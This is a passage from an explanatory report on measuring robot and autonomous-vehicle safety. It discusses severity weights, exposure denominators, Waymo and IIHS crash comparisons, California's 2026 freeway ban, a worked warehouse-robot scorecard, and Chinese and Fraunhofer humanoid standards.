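Two American agencies thus give opposite answers, although both use the words "serious" and "minor". This is probably mainly because police officers can't diagnose injuries, so many of the people they class as seriously hurt have milder injuries. MassDOT's figures also cover everyone in the crash and include economic costs, which FMCSA adds separately. The choice of injury scale can therefore matter more than the dollar value assigned to a life. In 2013, the U.S. Department of Transportation told analysts to test values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well as its main figure of $9.1 million. But if every injury is valued at a fixed fraction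 of a death, changing the value of a life doesn't change the ratio of 35.

With only eleven events in total, the 95% interval for the break-even weight runs from 1.4 to about 430, so the ranking would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed on w.

Ranking two robots by safety doesn't always require exact weights. Suppose robot X has five minor events and one serious one, while robot Y has two minor and four serious. Both have six events in total, but X has fewer serious ones, so X is no worse under any weights that count a serious event at least as heavily as a minor one. With any number of severity classes, if one robot has no more events than another at or above each level, it is no worse under any non-negative weights that never decrease with severity.

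### Koopman's objection

Koopman argues that a weighted total is not a sufficient test of safety, even with carefully chosen weights. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the number of pedestrians killed on American roads. Annual road deaths would fall from about 40,000, including 7,522 pedestrians, to about 22,600, all of them pedestrians.

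Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should then count as twice as bad as a passenger's, or three times. There would be about 32,500 fewer deaths among other road users and 15,000 more among pedestrians, so the change is an improvement only if a pedestrian's death counts less than the break-even weight of 2.2. He sees a bigger problem than choosing the weight, which is that any single total lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another.

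Koopman is also concerned about negligent driving, which a total of actual harm can miss. A car that runs a red light on an empty street, for example, adds nothing to the total. Koopman and Widen argue that courts don't let a good record cancel out a negligent act, and that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Koopman therefore wants cars to meet each of several separate requirements, without doing better on one to make up for failing another. They include causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, and obeying traffic rules unless there is a good reason to break them.

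Weighting violations by their potential severity is a partial solution. If one in 10,000 red-light violations kills someone, each can count as 0.0001 of a death, even when the street is empty. The total would then reflect reckless driving, but a car could still offset it by driving well elsewhere, which Koopman and Widen object to.

The usual reply is that delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths. Zipper (2026), who disputes this, describes supporters as implying that rules that slow the cars' arrival effectively kill people. Regulators have accepted some shift of risk before. Early American airbags killed about 300 people, many of them children, but saved far more, and regulators required safer designs instead of removing them. Koopman accepts that saving lives is good overall, but expects the public to accept a car that saves somewhat fewer lives and meets the other requirements first.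 This is partly a prediction about public opinion, and his ethical point about who bears the risk doesn't depend on it.

Separate requirements for each group have the same drawback as the cost limits described earlier, since a car that halves deaths still fails if it slightly exceeds one group's limit. Checking many groups also produces false alarms because one of them may look bad by chance, as with a benchmark's worst task.

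The objection is a good reason not to rely on a weighted total alone, because a total of 22,600 deaths doesn't show that all the victims were pedestrians. It is a weaker reason to reject weights altogether, because when two cars both meet every requirement, or neither does, somebody still has to decide whether ten minor injuries are worse than one serious injury.

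## How should exposure to hazards be counted?

An evaluator turns a total of harm into a rate by dividing it by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. The rate depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as exposure. The table shows five ways to count it for a hypothetical hospital delivery robot that bumped into people 10 times in a year, each time after someone stepped into its path.

| Exposure | Amount in the year | Contacts per 1,000 | Question the rate answers |
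|---|---:|---:|---|
| Distance | 4,000 km | 2.5 | How much risk does a longer route add? |
| Operating time | 2,000 hours | 5 | How often should the hospital expect a contact while the robot is on? |
| Tasks | 10,000 deliveries | 1 | How much harm comes with each delivery? |
| Time near people | 500 hours | 20 | How risky is it to be near the robot? |
| Encounters | 1,000 people stepping into its path | 10 | How well does the robot cope with this hazard? |

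Each of these rates is correct, but some can improve without the robot becoming any safer. If staff leave the robot switched on in its charging bay for another 2,000 hours, its rate per hour halves to 2.5, while its rate per delivery stays at 1. A rate per mile improves when more of the miles are easy. Suppose a driverless car crashes 3 times per million miles in the city centre and once per million in the suburbs. If 80% of its miles are in the centre, it averages 2.6 crashes per million miles. Cutting that share to 20% lowers the average to 1.4 with the same software.

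Counting encounters prevents both tricks, because parked hours and empty roads add no encounters. But it gives a robot no credit for staying out of people's way. The two kinds of rate are related:

**Contacts per hour = encounters per hour × contacts per encounter**

If the delivery robot switches to a service corridor where half as many people cross its path, patients and staff are safer, but its rate per encounter doesn't change. Evaluators who publish both the number of encounters and the rate per encounter show whether a robot avoids people or handles encounters well.

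Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that actuaries want a measure of exposure to be proportional to the expected loss and easy to obtain and verify. These aims can conflict. For the hospital robot, time near people is probably more closely proportional to expected loss than distance is, but measuring it takes reliable sensors and an agreed meaning of "near", whereas anyone can read distance off an odometer. Scanlon and colleagues counted nearly 20 studies that compared driverless cars with a benchmark, and all of them measured exposure by distance.

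### Reweighting a benchmark

Benchmark designers choose how many scenes of each kind to include, and their mix may be nothing like the place where the robot will work. A buyer can correct for this if the designers publish a violation rate for each kind of scene:

**Expected violation rate = Σₛ (share of scene type s in the intended use × violation rate in s)**

The invented robots below show how much the shares can matter.

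| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violation rate in crowded scenes | 1% | 3% |
| Violation rate in empty scenes | 4% | 1% |
| Average with equal weights | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Average where 90% of scenes are crowded | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Robot B wins on a benchmark with equal numbers of crowded and empty scenes, but in a busy station it would commit more than twice as many violations as Robot A. The two are equal when 60% of scenes are crowded, so a buyer needs to know only whether the real share is above or below that. (ISO 26262's exposure classes are a coarse version of such shares.)

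Reweighting can't supply a rate for kinds of scenes the benchmark never included. It can also make the result depend on very few events. If each robot ran 100 episodes of each kind, Robot A's 1% in crowded scenes would be a single episode and Robot B's 3% would be three, yet the crowded scenes carry 90% of the weight. The 1.5-percentage-point difference between the robots would have a standard error of 1.8 points. An evaluator who knows the intended use beforehand should therefore run more episodes of the scenes that are common in that use.

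### Building a human comparison rate

The largest real-world example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its researchers use the same formula to estimate how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars do.

They start with police records of crashes and official estimates of mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways. Local figures matter because human crash rates vary widely between cities. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Waymo's finding that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

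To be comparable with a driverless fleet's crash rate, the human rate must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's rate is like the rate for each driver, because it counts only the fleet's own cars and miles. Waymo gives the American figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A study that used the first figure would make a driverless fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to humans, as it is.

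The next step adjusts for where in each county the cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the map into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated

**Human benchmark = Σₛ (Waymo miles in cell s × human crash rate in cell s) / total Waymo miles**

Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles in the city centre of the earlier example and once per million miles in the suburbs. They drive 30% of their miles in the centre, so they average 1.9 crashes per million miles. The driverless car averages 2.6, which is higher, but it drives 80% of its miles in the centre. Human drivers with the same split would average 3.4, so the car's crash rate is 24% lower.

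Chen and colleagues used 21.9 million Waymo miles and found that this adjustment raised the human crash rate by 10–47% in San Francisco, depending on the severity of the crash, and by 12–20% in the Phoenix area. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The adjustment therefore mostly helps Waymo, which employs all the researchers. However, the same method would have lowered the human benchmark during early testing in San Francisco, when, according to Scanlon and colleagues, the cars drove in areas with below-average crash rates.

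The method doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. Researchers have lacked figures for how far people drive at each hour, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Chen and colleagues could test such an adjustment only in San Francisco, where it changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%.

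The last step corrects for crashes missing from police records. By a federal estimate, people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas operators of driverless cars must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo therefore increases the human rate for injury crashes. If the police know of only 68% of them, the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded number. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

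#### The RAVE checklist

Such choices can change the result, so 15 experts from Waymo, its former competitor Cruise, insurers and universities wrote guidance on them. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars' crash records with a benchmark. It recommends that researchers match both the crashes and the exposure, and show how much the result depends on uncertain choices. Where bias remains, it recommends that they prefer methods that make the driverless car look less safe than it is.

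The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one car drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

A denominator such as miles driven doesn't by itself make a comparison valid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about an early study of Waymo. The study's result depended on how the researchers built the benchmark as well as on the miles driven.

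### Waymo's results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives Waymo's published crash rates per million miles for these cars, which count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
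| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. They imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate. Because there are so few of these serious crashes, chance alone means the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

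The result for injury crashes doesn't depend much on the adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. If the location adjustment had also inflated the human rate by 47% everywhere, the largest increase Chen and colleagues found, the reduction would still be about 61%.

The improvement varies greatly with the type of crash. The table gives some of the counts for injury crashes.

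| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is about half the human rate. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the human rate. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo is unusually prone to rear-end crashes.

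#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, adjusted for unreported crashes by reducing the count of driverless crashes instead of increasing the human count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

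Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, so in most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit its car. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes alone, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

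The check isn't fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Two of the three researchers also helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The study supports this objection, since its researchers had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and they call their method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

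The IIHS and Waymo results differ widely in Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', based on a fairly small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS reports a 35% reduction in crashes and Waymo a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the reason may be that some Californian police forces record few or no crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer in the IIHS comparison. Missing records can't be the whole explanation, since IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles under the same state rules. Another possible reason is that IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting the streets by Waymo's mileage.

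### Criticisms and replies

One objection is that a Waymo car has no driver and sometimes no passengers, so fewer people in it can be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag reply is stronger because injuries and airbag deployments both fell by 82%. If empty seats explained most of the improvement, airbag deployments should have fallen much less than injuries.

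Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* argues that companies, critics and regulators often disagree because they use different standards. Waymo's benchmark compares its cars' crash rate with that of the drivers now on the road, which is the right comparison for estimating the effect on public safety. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles used a harder standard, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which accounts for better vehicles but not for better drivers. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, compared with 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

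A rate per mile also leaves out any extra driving that the service causes, such as empty trips between passengers. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. Its published rates imply a much wider margin, since about 5.6 Waymo miles would have to replace each mile of human driving before injury crashes increased.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if no one dies. The RAVE checklist warns against assuming that a reduction in minor crashes also applies to severe ones.

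The rates leave out some kinds of harm too. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police records. If a driver swerves round a stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post, the crash isn't in Waymo's total. The rates also combine data from every software version, which could hide a dangerous update.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo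 replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

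The published crash rates could not have revealed this problem, because they cover only surface streets and driving into a closure without hitting anything is not a crash. Even a count of such entries per mile could look reassuring. If a fleet entered 5 closures in 10 million freeway miles, its rate would be one entry per 2 million miles, but if it met only 50 closures, it would have entered a tenth of them. Exposure here should be counted as the number of closures met, which Waymo's safety page doesn't give.

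The ban is consistent with the low crash rate, because cars can crash much less than humans on ordinary streets and still handle one dangerous situation badly. Waymo's researchers have since extended their human benchmarks to freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues), so crash rates there can be compared once the cars have driven enough freeway miles. That comparison would still leave out cases where a car enters a construction zone but doesn't crash.

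Waymo had issued two safety recalls by November 30, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall addresses a known defect whether or not it has hurt anyone, so a low crash rate doesn't show that a fleet is free of such defects.

### Operators that don't publish mileage

American operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government, but not miles or hours driven. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage. Crash reports alone can't show whether a company with 50 crashes is safer than one with 100, because the second may have driven ten times as far.

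The reports do show what kinds of crash occurred. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, and acknowledges that this doesn't show crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18–19% for other operators. Cruise's crashes may have been more serious, or the company may have reported fewer trivial ones.

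Mileage allows a much stronger comparison. California's utilities regulator collected it from Waymo and Cruise during their early driverless service in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used those figures to show that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise had significantly more. Cruise had driven only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles, far too few to judge severe crashes.

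When mileage data are missing, researchers sometimes use one type of crash as a substitute, a method called induced exposure. To evaluate automatic brakes, they may assume that cars with and without the brakes are hit from behind equally often per mile, then compare how often each kind hits the car in front relative to how often it is hit from behind. This method would understate Waymo's improvement, because its cars are hit from behind 40% less often. The true 91% reduction in running into other vehicles would appear as 85%, since 0.09/0.60 is 0.15. An operator whose cars braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind more often would look safer than it was.

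### Factory and home robots

For factory robots, published statistics count machines and injuries but not the time people spend near the machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.3 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2023. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. Dividing deaths by robots gives a rate per machine, which is a poor measure of the danger to someone working beside one.

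Suppose a factory has 1,000 welding robots in cages. Each runs for 6,000 hours a year, and technicians spend 20 of those hours inside the cage. If there is one injury a year, the rate is one per 6 million operating hours, but one per 20,000 hours with a person inside, which is 300 times as high. The second rate is much more relevant to a robot meant to work without a cage.

Public data on home robots are even more limited. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries from consumer products using a sample of hospital emergency departments, but it doesn't record how long people used each product. No public source appears to give the hours that home robots operate near people, or how often they encounter a child, a pet or a hot pan. Reweighting a household benchmark by exposure therefore requires estimating these figures, for example by recording ordinary chores in a sample of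 homes. Makers of internet-connected robots could supply operating hours much more easily, but these alone wouldn't show how often anyone was within a robot's reach.

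## What should a joint report contain?

A warehouse is easier to measure than a home because its operator can log where the robots and workers are. Suppose two robots, A and B, each attempt 10,000 fetches in the same warehouse. In each fetch, the robot drives to a shelf, picks up an item and takes it to a packing station. A person comes within 2 metres in 4,000 of the fetches. A violation is any collision, or any pass closer than the protective separation distance. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no fetch has more than one violation and that the robots touch people only on the hand, where the ISO/TS 15066 limits are 280 newtons for brief contact and 140 newtons for sustained contact.

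### A worked scorecard

All the numbers are invented. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe successes | 9,130 | 9,435 |
| Unsafe successes | 70 | 65 |
| Safe failures | 770 | 475 |
| Unsafe failures | 30 | 25 |
| Success rate | 92.0% (91.5–92.5) | 95.0% (94.6–95.4) |
| Fetches with a violation | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) | 0.9% (0.7–1.1) |
| Average time per attempt | 90 s | 72 s |
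| Items fetched per hour | 36.8 | 47.5 |
| Latency, 99.9th percentile | 180 ms | 650 ms |
| Success with shelves moved and lights dimmed (500 extra fetches) | 86% (83–89) | 78% (74–81) |
| Hours with a person within 2 m | 25 | 20 |
| Collisions with objects | 50 (5 did damage) | 22 (2 did damage) |
| Contacts with people | 10 | 8 |
| … per 100 hours near people | 40 (19–74) | 40 (17–79) |
| Near misses with people | 40 | 60 |
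| … per 100 hours near people | 160 (114–218) | 300 (229–386) |
| Actual minus required distance, 1st percentile | −2 cm | −20 cm |
| Contacts above the force limit | 1 | 4 |
| … per 100 hours near people | 4 (0.1–22) | 20 (5–51) |
| … peak and duration | 308 N for 0.05 s | 308, 336 and 420 N for 0.05 s each; 420 N for 0.8 s |
| Force on a person ÷ limit, mean of 10 worst fetches | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Force on a person ÷ limit, worst fetch | 1.1 | 3.0 |

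Half of robot B's contacts with people exceed the force limit, compared with one in ten of robot A's. In one contact, B trapped a worker's hand against a rack at three times the limit for sustained contact. Yet B succeeds more often, works faster, has slightly fewer violations and does better on the four outcome counts, and the two robots touch people equally often per hour spent near them.

The tail figure uses the force on a person divided by the limit that applies, so it needs no severity weights. The mean of the ten worst fetches is below 1 for both robots, and the trapped hand is visible only because the scorecard also reports the worst fetch.

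Each row is worth its space only if it can change somebody's decision.

| Row | Decision it can change | With no people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcome counts | Whether failures need a supervisor | keep |
| Time and items per hour | How many robots to buy | keep |
| Slow-end latency | How fast the robot may drive near people, and whether its model can run on a remote server | usually drop |
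| Success in changed conditions | Whether to test again after rearranging the shelves | keep |
| Hours near people | How much harm to expect at this site | replace with operating hours |
| Collisions by partner and severity | Whether to add padding or insure the stock | keep for objects |
| Near misses and separation | Where to slow the robot or widen an aisle | drop |
| Force exceedance | Whether people may share the aisle | keep only for fragile stock |
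| Tail figure | Whether the worst outcome is acceptable at all | replace with repair cost |
| Intervals | Whether to test longer before deciding | keep |

If robots keep moving while a technician clears a jam in the aisle, the site does not count as having "no people nearby," and its operator still needs the report's rows about people.

### What a buyer, a researcher and a regulator would conclude

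To handle a million items a year with each robot working 5,000 hours, a buyer would need six of Robot A or five of Robot B. At the observed rates, A would cause about 110 contacts above the limit in a year and B about 420. Choosing A would therefore require one more robot but avoid roughly 300 painful contacts a year. A buyer with no workers present while the robots run would choose B, unless the shelves move often, because A does better after shelves have moved.

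A researcher would be more careful about the force result. If both robots had the same true rate per hour near people, at least four of the five contacts above the limit would be B's about 13% of the time. The difference in near misses is much harder to attribute to chance, although all these intervals are somewhat too narrow if the robots repeat the same routes. B's latency may explain the near misses. When a robot driving at 1.4 metres per second meets someone walking towards it at 1.6, an extra 0.47 seconds of delay brings them another 1.4 metres closer. The researcher could check whether B's near misses coincide with its slow responses, then test B again with a faster computer.

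A regulator who treats the ISO/TS 15066 values as a pass mark would fail both robots without needing to rank them, because both exceeded the limit. Repeating the trial after a repair would show little about whether the repair worked. By the rule of three, 10,000 fetches without such a contact would rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, three times A's rate before the repair. The regulator would need to know what caused each contact, and would want force measurements at the places and speeds where a collision would be worst.

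### What guidelines for robot experiments ask for

Few published evaluations come close to this scorecard. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complain that many papers give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They recommend publishing all of these, plus the timing of the runs, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. The evaluator should also not know which policy is running.

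Their own experiments show why such details matter. A policy folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts, but in none of 8 after someone reorganised the lab, even though the shirt started in the same positions. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

Safety reporting is optional in these guidelines. The researchers suggest that evaluators answer a list of yes-or-no questions for each run, and their list for flipping a pancake includes whether the robot collided with anything. One policy succeeded in 11 of 17 runs and collided in 2, so between 9 and 11 runs succeeded without a collision. Their example report, on placing an energy bar on a tray, covers smoothness, grasp height and causes of failure, but gives no collision count and states that "we did not consider collisions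 with other items as failures".

Later work has done more to standardise capability measures than to collect safety data. The software library by Wagh and Rudrasamudram, for instance, still has no safety results. ISO 18646-5 (ISO, 2026) sets performance tests for how legged service robots move. In China, an industry standard for benchmarking robots that use AI took effect in June 2026. It covers test environments, tasks, procedures and scoring, in simulation and on real robots, according to 郭 (2026), in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*.

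### China's humanoid standards

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers platforms for testing in simulation. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led drafting of the part on motion control, explained some of the figures in an interview with Beijing Daily (北京日报), *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

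| Ability | Figure |
|---|---|
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% success |
| Grasping objects that deform or break easily | at least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information | at least 95% accuracy |
| Moving a heavy object | 15 kg or more (recommended) |
| Updating data on the robot's own joints and posture | at least 200 times a second |
| Calculating whole-body movement | at most 20 ms per cycle |
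| Controlling the joints | at most 1 ms per cycle (recommended) |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | at least 1 m/s |
| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s (suggested) |

E Lei calls the figures a minimum. The newspaper calls the 0.5-metre limit both a suggestion and a red line for safety. At least two of the standards, on motion control and manipulation, are voluntary, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026).

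These minimum requirements would cover only part of the scorecard. An 85% success rate with fragile objects doesn't show whether the robot leaves the other 15% on the shelf or crushes them. The response times are for the robot's internal control cycles, so a robot could meet all three and still take 650 milliseconds to react to a person. None of the figures in the interview limits contact force or near misses.

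A success floor also means little without a minimum number of trials. In a test of 20 grasps with a 90% floor, a robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 21% chance of passing, and a robot with a true rate of 90% has about a 32% chance of failing.

The industry ministry issued another five humanoid robot standards in November 2026, some of them on evaluating capability, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that a draft plan proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering safety as well as capability testing.

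### The Fraunhofer IPA benchmark

Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, offers a benchmark that measures contact force. It covers six areas: basic capabilities, complex capabilities such as climbing stairs, suitability for cleanrooms, functional safety, cybersecurity and energy use (Fraunhofer IPA, 2026). Its first full trial was on the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The robot stabilised itself well and ran for 1 hour 49 minutes of mixed standing and walking on one charge. The researchers also found a Bluetooth flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take complete control of the robot. In collisions, the robot could exert more than 500 newtons of force.

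Fraunhofer IPA's earlier safety guide, *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), gives detailed measurements for a G1 that weighed 35 kilograms and stood 1.32 metres tall.

| Collision with the G1 | Average peak force |
|---|---:|
| Hand strikes downwards, normal speed | 190 N |
| Hand strikes downwards, in half the time | 500 N |
| Hand strikes forwards | 140 N |
| Clamping between upper arm and body | 130 N |
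| Robot walks into the sensor at about 1 m/s | 170–530 N, depending on the part that hits |

For comparison, the limits for brief contact are 220 newtons for the abdomen and 280 for the chest or hand. Each figure in the table averages the peak forces from at least three trials, so some individual impacts were probably harder. The same sensor, with a stiff spring, measured every collision, so a softer part of the body would probably have received less force.

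These measurements also help to judge China's suggested speed limit. In the spring model described earlier, force is proportional to closing speed, so a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1 would cut the force of the hardest collision from 530 newtons to about 265, which is below the chest limit but above the abdomen limit. The relationship is only approximate, because making the hand strike in half the time multiplied its force by 2.6 instead of 2. The limit also applies only to the robot's own speed, so if a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the closing speed is 2.1 and the benefit disappears.

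Fraunhofer IPA measures the G1 robot's capability and safety in separate tests, so the results can show that it walks well and hits hard, but not how often it would hit someone while doing a job.

### Cost, selective quotation and leaderboards

The most practical objection to a joint report is the time and equipment it requires. Robot A needs 250 hours for its 10,000 fetches, which is a working week for five robots. Measuring force takes special equipment. For example, COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)*, a test protocol for factory arms, requires an instrument that imitates the body, like those described earlier. Few university labs could fill in every row for every paper.

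A small required core could consist of the definitions of success and violation, the four outcome counts, the total time of all attempts, the hours near people and a description of the worst event. A lab with one robot arm and a camera can supply all of that. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that a longer list of questions is worth the evaluator's time, because someone is already watching when real robots are tested. Rows that need instruments can be optional, as long as the report marks missing values "not measured" rather than omitting the rows. The core alone would show that Robot B trapped someone's hand, but not how much force it applied.

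A long report also gives companies more results to quote selectively. Robot B's maker could truthfully advertise a higher success rate and fewer violations than its rival. Companies can also choose which tests to run. The Fraunhofer benchmark lets them commission single modules, so a manufacturer could pay for the energy tests and skip functional safety. But a report with only a success rate is already selective, and a longer one at least lets critics point out what an advertisement omits. Requiring anyone who quotes a success rate to quote the whole core would help further.

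Published raw logs would help most. The log for this trial could be a spreadsheet with one line per fetch, giving the starting conditions, software version, outcome, time, longest delay, smallest separation margin, and, for any contact, what or whom the robot touched, the peak force and the duration. Readers could then apply a different force limit or recalculate the tail. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also urge researchers to release their evaluation data, and they warn that robot data are often hard to use because nobody has explained what the columns mean. A company could still delete its worst runs, but the gaps would be visible if it announced the number of fetches beforehand and numbered the lines. An independent evaluator could also check a sample of the lines against video that is too private to publish.

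A leaderboard can still rank robots when the report has more than 20 rows. It can apply a harm limit, as described earlier, and sort the remaining robots by items per hour. If the harm limit were two contacts above the force limit in 10,000 fetches, Robot A would lead, while Robot B would lead in a category for warehouses without people. The leaderboard would not have a single winner for every use, because different uses have different requirements. A release on idw, a German science news service, describes another Fraunhofer IPA tool that sets separate requirements for each job. Loading trucks places the highest demands on manipulation, cognition and safety, while operating a machine is less demanding because the work is more structured.
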